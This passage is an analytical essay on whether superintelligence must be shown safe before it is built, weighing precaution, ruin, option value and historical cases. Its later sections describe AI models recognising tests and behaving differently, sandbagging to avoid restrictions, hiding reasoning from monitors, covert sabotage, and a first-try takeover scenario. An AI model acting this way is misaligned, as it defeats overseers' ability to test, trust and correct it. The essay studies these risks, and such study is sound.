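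Kelly's rule cannot support the whole argument, because it assumes that going broke is intolerable and does not prove it. The rule maximises the average logarithm of the gambler's money, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it forbids staking everything on any bet that might lose. A gambler who valued every dollar equally would be right to stake everything on a favourable bet. The rule also assumes that the gambler can divide the stake. Some of Alexander's readers pointed out that AI developers can do this too, by building one system, seeing how it behaves and then building a slightly stronger one. But this limits the stake only while the systems are too weak to take control, and it gives useful warning only if the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

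### Taleb on ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give the most developed version of the argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They limit the precautionary principle to ruin, an irreversible loss that rules out any later gains, as when a gambler goes bankrupt or a species goes extinct.

Small chances of ruin add up. If a society takes a 1 per cent chance of ruin 100 times, its chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, even if each gamble looked reasonable by itself. Taleb and colleagues point out that whoever accepts one such risk has the same reason to accept the next. They conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

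This conclusion goes too far, because ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the risks do not shrink quickly enough. If the first gamble carries a 1 per cent risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving all of them, however many there are, is about 98 per cent. A society might also take one such risk and then stop. Whether superintelligence would be one gamble or many depends on how it arrives. If ten companies each trained one new system a year, and each system carried an independent 1 per cent chance of ruin, humanity's chance of surviving a decade would be about 37 per cent.

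Taleb and colleagues also argue that permanent harm is infinite, so no finite benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But infinite losses make it impossible to compare two options that both carry some chance of ruin. A ban on superintelligence with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to extinction would count as exactly as bad as building it. They try to avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, arguing that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. That argument covers their own example of scratching one's nose, but not a new technology or a new kind of world government. It is better to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss and compare the probabilities.

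Their treatment of parallel cases is more useful. They ask whether the harm could spread to the whole system. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but that death does not cause other deaths, and it may make other people more careful. So they reject the complaint that precaution would keep everybody at home. They say progress has come from tinkering in which mistakes stayed small, and they want mistakes to stay small.

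On this test, they exempt small amounts of nuclear energy from the precautionary principle. Its risks are well studied and accidents stay local, so governments can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would apply the principle to large amounts, in case nuclear energy carries a danger nobody has noticed. They leave the line between small and large to further analysis, so it is unclear whether the world's roughly 400 reactors count as a small amount.

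Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops fail the test because the plants breed with wild relatives and almost everyone eats them. By 2014 nearly 90 per cent of American maize was genetically modified. Critics can cite these crops as another parallel case, since Americans have grown them since the 1990s without an ecological disaster. Taleb and colleagues would reply that surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. That is true, but everyone knows how a revolver kills, and they say little about how modified maize could ruin the whole planet. If the ability to spread is enough to justify a ban, the rule will ban many harmless things. Defenders of the advance-safety argument who borrow this rule should also require a plausible route from the technology to the catastrophe.

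One can accept this difference without favouring precaution in general. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for their book, complain that governments regulate far too much. They think the FDA kills many more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping bad ones, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear industry. They would make up for a halt in AI by speeding up other research, including work on making people healthier and smarter. They single out superintelligence because mistakes with other technologies leave survivors.

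### What waiting is worth

Irreversibility is a reason to wait even for people who set aside infinite losses. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness when nobody knows how much people will later value it. Development cannot be undone, so waiting a year keeps both choices open. Economists now use the term option value for what people gain by delaying an irreversible choice until they know more.

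Suppose a project yields 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is not, with a 0.5 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Building it now is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95 on average. The developers could instead wait one period, find out for certain whether it is safe, and build only if it is. A gain that comes one period later is worth nine tenths as much to them, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.995 × 10 = 8.96. They should therefore wait, even though building now is worth more on average than never building.

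The advantage of waiting disappears if either assumption changes. If they could undo a failure at a total loss of 5, building now would be worth 9.93. If waiting taught them nothing, they would face the same gamble one period later.

| | Build now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is permanent and waiting reveals the truth | 4.95 | **8.96** |
| Developers can undo a failure at a loss of 5 | **9.93** | 8.96 |
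| Failure is permanent and waiting reveals nothing | **4.95** | 4.46 |

In this example, waiting is worthwhile if the developers have more than an 11 per cent chance of learning the truth, so the wait does not have to be very informative. Whether they can learn it without building the system is a separate dispute.

The size of the risk also matters. Even if developers always learned the truth by waiting, waiting would be better only if the chance of disaster were above about one in 1,000. Ball, who puts the chance of an AI takeover at one in 10,000, could accept the whole calculation and still build now. But if the possible loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even point would fall to about one in 100,000, and waiting would be better even on Ball's estimate. If the chance of disaster in the original example were 5 per cent, building now would be worth −40.5. In that case, developers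 who could learn nothing by waiting should never build.

A longer delay makes a safe project worth less. Tegmark told Ball that getting superintelligence safely in 20 years would be much better than rushing to build it in three. If each period in the example is a year and the developers lose a tenth of the value annually, a safe project 20 years away is worth only 1.21, so they should gamble now. If they lose 2 per cent a year, it is worth 6.64 and they should wait. People will differ about the rate for good reasons. Someone with an incurable disease, for example, may have nothing to gain from a cure that comes in 20 years. When the risk is several per cent, though, the developers should not build now however impatient they are, because doing so is worth less than nothing.

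### The first atomic bomb

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to consider an irrecoverable catastrophe before their first test. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If this released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the whole atmosphere might burn. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later called this "the ultimate catastrophe". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance.

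The physicists compared the energy fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy such hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the reaction dies out. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test in New Mexico. Where measurements were missing, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature that none of the bombs then under consideration could produce.

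That was strong evidence but not proof. The three men recommended further work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was poor. In October 1945, Teller had also told a colleague that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists were extrapolating further from what they knew. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton years later, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that chance equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Other physicists denied that there had ever been a real chance, so the figure may not reflect how anyone decided.

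Trinity is the best example of people producing evidence of safety before a step that nobody had taken. It refutes premise 3 only if "shown safe" means proved safe. The physicists could produce that evidence because the question depended on one comparison, between energy gained and energy lost, and they understood most of the physics behind it. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for superintelligence.

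Knowing the physics did not always protect them either. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, although its designers had predicted between 4 and 8. They had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. An error of that size would have used up a safety margin of 1.6, although the calculation about the atmosphere used pessimistic assumptions. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory repeated the analysis more thoroughly and found that even if the oceans contained 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

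### Particle colliders

The Bravo example comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which examines how far to trust a calculation that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Its main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Critics had suggested that a collision could create a black hole, a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or a bubble of a different kind of vacuum that expands at the speed of light.

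The main reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have produced such collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies than any collider can reach, and the Moon and the stars are still there. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from observation and does not depend on having the right theory of exotic particles.

The safety argument from cosmic rays needed two corrections. A cosmic ray hitting the Moon would throw out any dangerous product so fast that it might pass through harmlessly, whereas a collider can produce slow ones that stay. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in New York State, allowed for this and put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. Five years after the collider started, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found another gap. Even if planets were destroyed all the time, any observers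 would be on the planets that survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues draw a general lesson from such mistakes. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion really gives the risk if its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

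*P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).*

If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then the chance of both is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. A study of medical journals estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The 1999 analysis had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere.

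For the Large Hadron Collider, at the European laboratory CERN, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The world had 6.5 billion people in 2008, so if the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified so low a number, and they wanted further analysis before CERN relied on its safety report. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point by contrasting the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of with the chance of an error in the safety assessment, which might be one in 100 or even one in ten.

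CERN started the collider in September 2008 anyway, probably rightly. A flaw in the assessment would not by itself make the collider dangerous, and the case for safety did not rest on a single argument. The first argument from Mangano and Steven Giddings was that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If both points were wrong, either a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed the dense old stars astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some cases in which the previous one fails.

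Developers of superintelligence could use the same method, but they would have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because superintelligences have not been occurring in nature for billions of years. Any argument they offered would also be much newer than nuclear physics, and so more likely to be flawed. The formula also applies to confident pessimists. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate just as it raises a very low one, so Tegmark's figure of over 90 per cent should fall somewhat.

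They also faced a version of the proves-too-much objection. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so their argument seems to forbid dropping pencils. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This is a good answer, and defenders of premise 3 can use it against the silliest parallel cases. But they must then show that the risks of building superintelligence and of not building it don't cancel out too.

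### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently applied a premise much like premise 3 to their own work. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one. All known life, for instance, builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it. It could then infect people, animals and plants across the world, and nobody could recall it.

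The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support work towards it. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce.

The scientists' argument against creating mirror bacteria has the same form as the advance-safety argument, including the condition for lifting the restriction and the exception for narrower tools. Their demand was not impossible to meet, since they had already learned a good deal about the danger from immunology and from experiments on mirror molecules, without making a mirror cell. So a critic cannot say that premise 3 always gives absurd results. The case was easier than superintelligence in one respect, though, because few people had much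 to gain from mirror bacteria.

### The dangers of a ban

In his Cato Institute article on the "paralyzing principle", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues, much as Harris and Holm did, that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. He thinks people overlook this because some dangers are more vivid than others and because they wrongly assume that nature is benign. Taleb and colleagues reply that he fails to separate local harm from global ruin, and that people can trust nature's long record without believing that nature is benign. Their distinction answers most examples of harmful caution, such as delaying a drug, because these cost lives but do not threaten everyone. Sunstein himself has defended narrower principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms. But separating local harm from global ruin does not help if a ban on superintelligence could also end in ruin.

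One way this might happen, as the *Persuasion* essay suggested, is that humanity dies of something a superintelligence would have prevented. This worry is weak for natural disasters. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, or one in 20 million over a 50-year ban, which is 2,000 times smaller than Ball's estimate of the risk from AI. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are much more likely, but nobody knows how much a superintelligence would reduce those dangers, and a badly controlled one could add to them.

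Ball's fear that licensing would help bring about a tyranny is more serious. He imagines a state where a few people control a decisive means of violence, a protected middle class lives off its legal privileges, and a large underclass has almost no power over its own life. Such a state might last a very long time if machines did the work of its soldiers and police. But building superintelligence could concentrate power too. Tegmark told Ball that Bernie Sanders and others who signed the Statement on Superintelligence fear that a tiny group in San Francisco will end up with more power than anyone in history. A company that controlled an obedient superintelligence would be a greater threat to liberty than a licensing office.

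The danger in a ban comes mainly from exemptions and enforcement. If a government forbids everyone else to build superintelligence but secretly keeps building it, Ball is right to be afraid. Enforcement would also require new powers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that governments would have to make sure nobody was using AI chips to develop more capable systems, and they suggest building kill switches into the chips. They expect most people to notice little, because existing chatbots could stay and few people own data centres. They may be right, but a bad government could use the same controls against its critics. Taleb and colleagues warn in general that removing a dangerous activity is safer than adding a new structure to contain it, and a ban would remove the activity but add a structure to enforce its removal.

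A mistaken ban is still easier to correct than a mistaken superintelligence. The United States repealed its prohibition of alcohol after 13 years. Some restrictions last much longer than they should, and repeal comes too late for people who die waiting for a cure. But a ban's main advantage is that later generations can repeal it and build superintelligence, and it would lose that advantage if it destroyed citizens' freedom to change the law.

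### When precaution is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has suggested conditions that keep precaution from forbidding everything. He adapts them from John Rawls's discussion of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following that rule is reasonable, on Gardiner's account, when:

- people have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
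- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept;
- all the outcomes they are considering are realistic, and not merely conceivable.

Electricity does not meet these conditions, because people cared a lot about the gains and could tolerate the accidents. Colliders do not meet the last one, because the cosmic-ray evidence makes the catastrophe unrealistic. Mirror bacteria seem to meet all four.

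Superintelligence clearly meets the first condition, since Ball's and Tegmark's estimates are so far apart. It meets the third if extinction is a realistic outcome, which Ball disputes. He told Tegmark that he had seen no persuasive account of how extinction would happen. Whether it meets the condition about gains is just as debatable. People give up little by waiting if Tegmark is right about what controllable tools can do, but if those tools could not cure the main diseases, many people would care very much about what they were missing.

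These conditions favour a temporary ban over a permanent one. A generation that waits 20 years gives up some benefits, but it can use the time to find out whether narrower systems provide them. A permanent ban denies every later generation the benefits that only a superintelligence could provide, and it has to be enforced for ever. It is much harder to believe that people would care little about that loss, or that the enforcers would never abuse their power.

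## Whether a system that can work against its testers is different

Defenders of the safety demand say that a capable AI system with the wrong goals, unlike a frayed wire or a cracked reactor vessel, might try to pass inspection and behave better while an engineer is watching. If so, people would learn much less about a superintelligence from the kinds of tests they rely on for other technologies.

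The worry is adversarial optimization, a search by the system under test, or by someone else, for behaviour that passes the test without having the property tested for. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers train AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, and a system can score well by impressing the judge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

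Clearer rules may not help much. In his essay on arguments against AI safety, Bengio imagines a developer who gives a system a goal and a rough description of unacceptable behaviour. Unless the system can easily reach the goal under every reading of the description, it is likely to find a reading that fits the wording but defeats the purpose, as a company's lawyers do with a statute. Legislators close loopholes after companies find them, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do this with a superintelligence.

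### What a clean record is worth

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is unsafe. A safe system passes every test, and an unsafe one fails each test with probability *f*, independently of the others. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a system is unsafe after it has passed *n* tests in a row:

*P(unsafe given n passes) = 0.1 × (1 − f)ⁿ / [0.1 × (1 − f)ⁿ + 0.9].*

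If *f* is 5 per cent, an unsafe system has only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing all 100 tests, so a clean record cuts the chance that the system is unsafe to about 0.07 per cent. But if an unsafe system recognises nearly every test and behaves well in it, *f* might be only 0.01 per cent. The system would then pass all 100 tests 99 per cent of the time, and a clean record would leave the chance that it is unsafe at about 9.9 per cent. The tester would need about 51,000 clean tests to bring that down to 0.07 per cent. If the system recognised every test, no number of clean tests would be enough.

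Testers will not usually know which kind of unsafe system they might have. If the 10 per cent chance that the system is unsafe is split evenly between clumsy systems, which fail 5 per cent of tests, and concealing ones, which fail 0.01 per cent, then 100 clean tests lower that chance to about 5.2 per cent. The tests nearly rule out the clumsy kind. More than 99 per cent of the remaining risk comes from the concealing kind, and the 3/*n* rule does not limit how often those systems fail in real use.

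### Whether models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks and asked which came from tests. Of these records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model on how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

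Those models were answering a direct question, so their scores show how well they can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted. But models sometimes raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested at a rate that rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model voiced this awareness so often that the results would have been unreliable.

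Recognising a test makes it misleading only if the model then behaves differently. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower on tests of ability after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), gives a more direct comparison, using two Anthropic models and a task on which they tended to cheat. When the instructions included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53. The blogger used one task, spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a test that always included the line would have made Fable 5.2 appear to cheat about a fifth as often as it did without it.

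OpenAI has found a bias in the other direction. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), two OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Each model mentioned being tested in at least 57 per cent of test runs and in at most 23.5 per cent of real ones.

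The researchers think a model's belief about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers matched the tests to real cases only roughly, but the study shows that evaluation awareness can make a model look worse than it is. The constructed example assumed that safe systems never fail the test. If they sometimes do, a failed test is weaker evidence of danger.

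### Reasoning that is harder to read

A tester who distrusts a model's behaviour can read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this became harder in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the change "a substantial decrease".

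OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if a model becomes harder to monitor, the number of flags can fall without any improvement in its behaviour. This is probably not the whole explanation, because OpenAI also found in testing that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did. Even so, a drop in flags would be more reassuring from a model whose reasoning was as easy to read as before.

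The way engineers build a model can make it opaque. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

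### No proof of hostile goals

None of these findings shows that a model has a stable aim of harming or deceiving people. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), examines the evidence for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and compares it with the attempts to teach apes language that began in the 1960s. Researchers were delighted when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they had not measured how often such combinations would come up by chance. In the 1970s the psychologist Herb Terrace went through the recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

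Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar faults. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 tricked a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but leave out that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker. Some experimenters tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then treat its obedience as scheming. They also object to saying that a model "knows" it is being tested because it can tell records of tests from records of real use. An image classifier can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise calls the evidence for deliberate scheming "limited, often anecdotal". Both papers came out before the agent incidents of summer 2026.

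These are good reasons to doubt that today's models are plotting, but they do not make the tests more trustworthy. One of the paper's own examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to cues that his trainer gave without knowing it. Hans had no plan to deceive anyone, yet the people who believed he could do arithmetic were wrong. The constructed example likewise assumes only that an unsafe system passes tests, for whatever reason. Training might produce a system that behaves well in anything resembling a test and badly elsewhere, without giving it any lasting goal.

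Intent matters more once the testers improve the test. The horse Clever Hans could no longer answer correctly when he could not see the questioner, but a system with a stable goal and enough ability would look for another way to pass.

### Volkswagen, bacteria and banks

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. For more than a year after the results appeared, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the truth to regulators in September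 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Years of laboratory tests had revealed nothing about these cars, because the software made them almost certain to pass.

Bacteria get past drugs and tests without any intentions. Those that happen to survive an antibiotic multiply, and the drug stops working. In 2006 doctors in the Swedish county of Halland noticed that chlamydia diagnoses had fallen by about a quarter. This happened because a strain had lost the piece of DNA that two widely used tests detected, not because the disease had become rarer. Patients who carried the strain tested negative, went untreated and passed it on.

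Institutions conceal faults too. In the months before it collapsed in September 2008, the bank Lehman Brothers made its debts look smaller by moving about 50 billion dollars of assets off its books just before the end of a quarter and taking them back soon afterwards.

So AI is not the only thing that can work against its testers, as one would expect from Grace's comparison with corporations. People allow cars and banks even though the companies behind them sometimes cheat. A defender who relied on this feature alone would have to forbid cars and banks too, and the proves-too-much objection would succeed. At most, the feature explains why a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety for superintelligence than for a reactor. Justifying a ban also requires another difference, such as irreversible failure.

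Researchers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars on the road, using a measurement that the software had not been written to recognise and could not adapt to. The closest equivalent for AI is to watch models in real use or to build tests from that use. OpenAI tries both. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model can detect even a simulation made from real conversations, through inconsistencies in what its tools return. Newer models may also detect a simulation that seemed realistic to older ones. Watching real use avoids this problem, but with a superintelligence it might reveal the danger only after people had lost control.

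### When the tester is less capable

A more promising difference is that a superintelligence would be more capable than its testers. Volkswagen's engineers knew their engines better than the university researchers did, but the researchers could understand the trick once they found it.

Yampolskiy argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that only someone equally intelligent could predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, because anyone who could predict all its decisions could also make them. He later repeated the claim with Hunt. But a tester does not need to predict every decision. A weak chess player who cannot predict a champion's moves can still predict who will win. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour.

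Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never find the factors of a large number can still check a proposed pair by multiplying them. A less capable tester can do well when they know what to look for and can check it without relying on the system. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying. Investigators became suspicious partly because he had bought a house for $540,000 in cash on a salary of less than $70,000. A cleverer spy would have hidden the money. Greater ability becomes dangerous when it lets the tested party control this other evidence as well.

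Today's models still make mistakes that people can find. When an automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice at first suspected the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations did not match those in the code. Nobody knows how quickly such mistakes will disappear as models improve, but a superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes that people could catch.

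Testers can also use AI. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures, and Infobae reports that these agents have found models fabricating records without telling the user. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that such audits show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in real use. The audits narrow the gap between tester and system only if the auditor is nearly as capable as the model it examines, and an auditor that capable would need testing too.

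### The charge of assuming misalignment

Critics say this reply assumes what it should prove. They argue that nobody has shown that a superintelligence would have bad goals, yet defenders suppose that it has them and is hiding them. Every clean test then becomes another sign that it hides them well, so no result could count in its favour.

Passing tests can never make it more likely that a system is unsafe, because a concealing system passes no more often than a safe one. In the example with two kinds of unsafe system, 100 clean tests cut the risk from 10 to 5.2 per cent, even though nearly all of the remaining risk came from concealment.

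The better answer is that a test counts as evidence against a possibility only if it can exclude that possibility. The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies the sea with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. A critic does not have to assume that smaller creatures exist to point out that the net would miss them, so the catch cannot settle the question.

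If an unsafe system would fail only 0.01 per cent of tests, then 100 clean tests should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger, whether they began with Ball's 0.01 per cent or Tegmark's 90 per cent. Critics are therefore right that defenders need a separate argument for their starting estimate. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. He accepts that such a survey is not enough to decide policy. It records experts' intuitions about systems that do not exist, so it is a reason to take the danger seriously but does not measure it.

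Defenders should also say what evidence would change their minds. It could come from the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes simple classifiers that could tell test prompts from real ones by reading this activity in each of six models, though far from perfectly. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered such internal signals and the models' behaviour in safety tests changed. A tester who could reliably suppress a model's awareness of being tested would learn much more from a clean record. If suppressing that awareness raised an unsafe system's failure rate from 0.01 to 1 per cent, 500 clean tests would give about as much reassurance as 51,000 did at the lower rate.

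Nobody has shown that this method would work on a superintelligence, which might notice the interference. But a defender of the demand who would reject such evidence even if the method worked is asking that superintelligence never be built, and should stop presenting this as a request to wait.

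## Whether useful feedback will come in time

Most technologies became safer because people survived the failures and corrected their causes. Defenders of the safety demand say superintelligence would be different because the most instructive failure would leave nobody able to correct its cause. Critics reply that developers will see many smaller failures first. The two sides disagree about how much people can learn from those failures and how long they will have to do so.

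### The first critical try

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". That try is the first time an AI system is able to take control if its goals are wrong. Before then, developers can watch a system misbehave, retrain it and try again. If a system that can take control turns out to have goals that lead it to do so, developers will not get a chance to retrain it.

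In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why practice on weaker systems does not reassure them. Someone considering making a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country could first let him play dictator of a small town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still refuse him the job, so the trial would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Testers could trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to seize power, but then they would be studying a system that people can fool. They could also try to read its internal states, but they would be relying on a theory of how those states change as a system becomes far more intelligent, and nobody could have tested that theory.

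This difficulty would remain even if the system hid nothing. Bob might sincerely intend to rule well and then change his mind once he had the army.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers cannot test on the real journey or repair by hand after launch. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software produced figures in imperial units and another team's expected metric ones. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they understand their machine very well. The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, worked even though the failure of any one of 344 parts or steps could have ended the mission. But its builders knew what space would be like and could chill and shake the parts on the ground. They could also learn from decades of earlier spacecraft, including the first six attempts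 to send a probe to Mars, which all failed.

Their book also compares superintelligence to nuclear reactors and computer security. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and the margin between a steady reaction and a runaway one is narrow. In computer security, programmers have to guard against inputs that nobody would send by accident, because attackers look for them. People have partly overcome both difficulties, but mostly by learning from accidents and break-ins. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would combine all of these difficulties and allow no such accidents.

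They also imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, and destruction for failing. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have had a huge number of successful predictions and only a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The laws would still have failed them at speeds close to that of light. This is a fair warning that success in familiar conditions may not carry over to new ones. But Newton's laws were accurate enough to get astronauts to the Moon. How badly a theory fails depends on how much the new conditions differ from the familiar ones, and the example doesn't show how large that difference would be on the first critical try. An article in Lawfare notes that the two men leave questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system.

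### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a good test of how well people can judge a new machine before they have much experience with it. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in January 1986, reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

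Shuttles flew 135 times before NASA retired them in 2011. Challenger and Columbia were lost, and all 14 astronauts aboard them died. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been less than one in a million. On the engineers' estimate, it would have been about 39 per cent.

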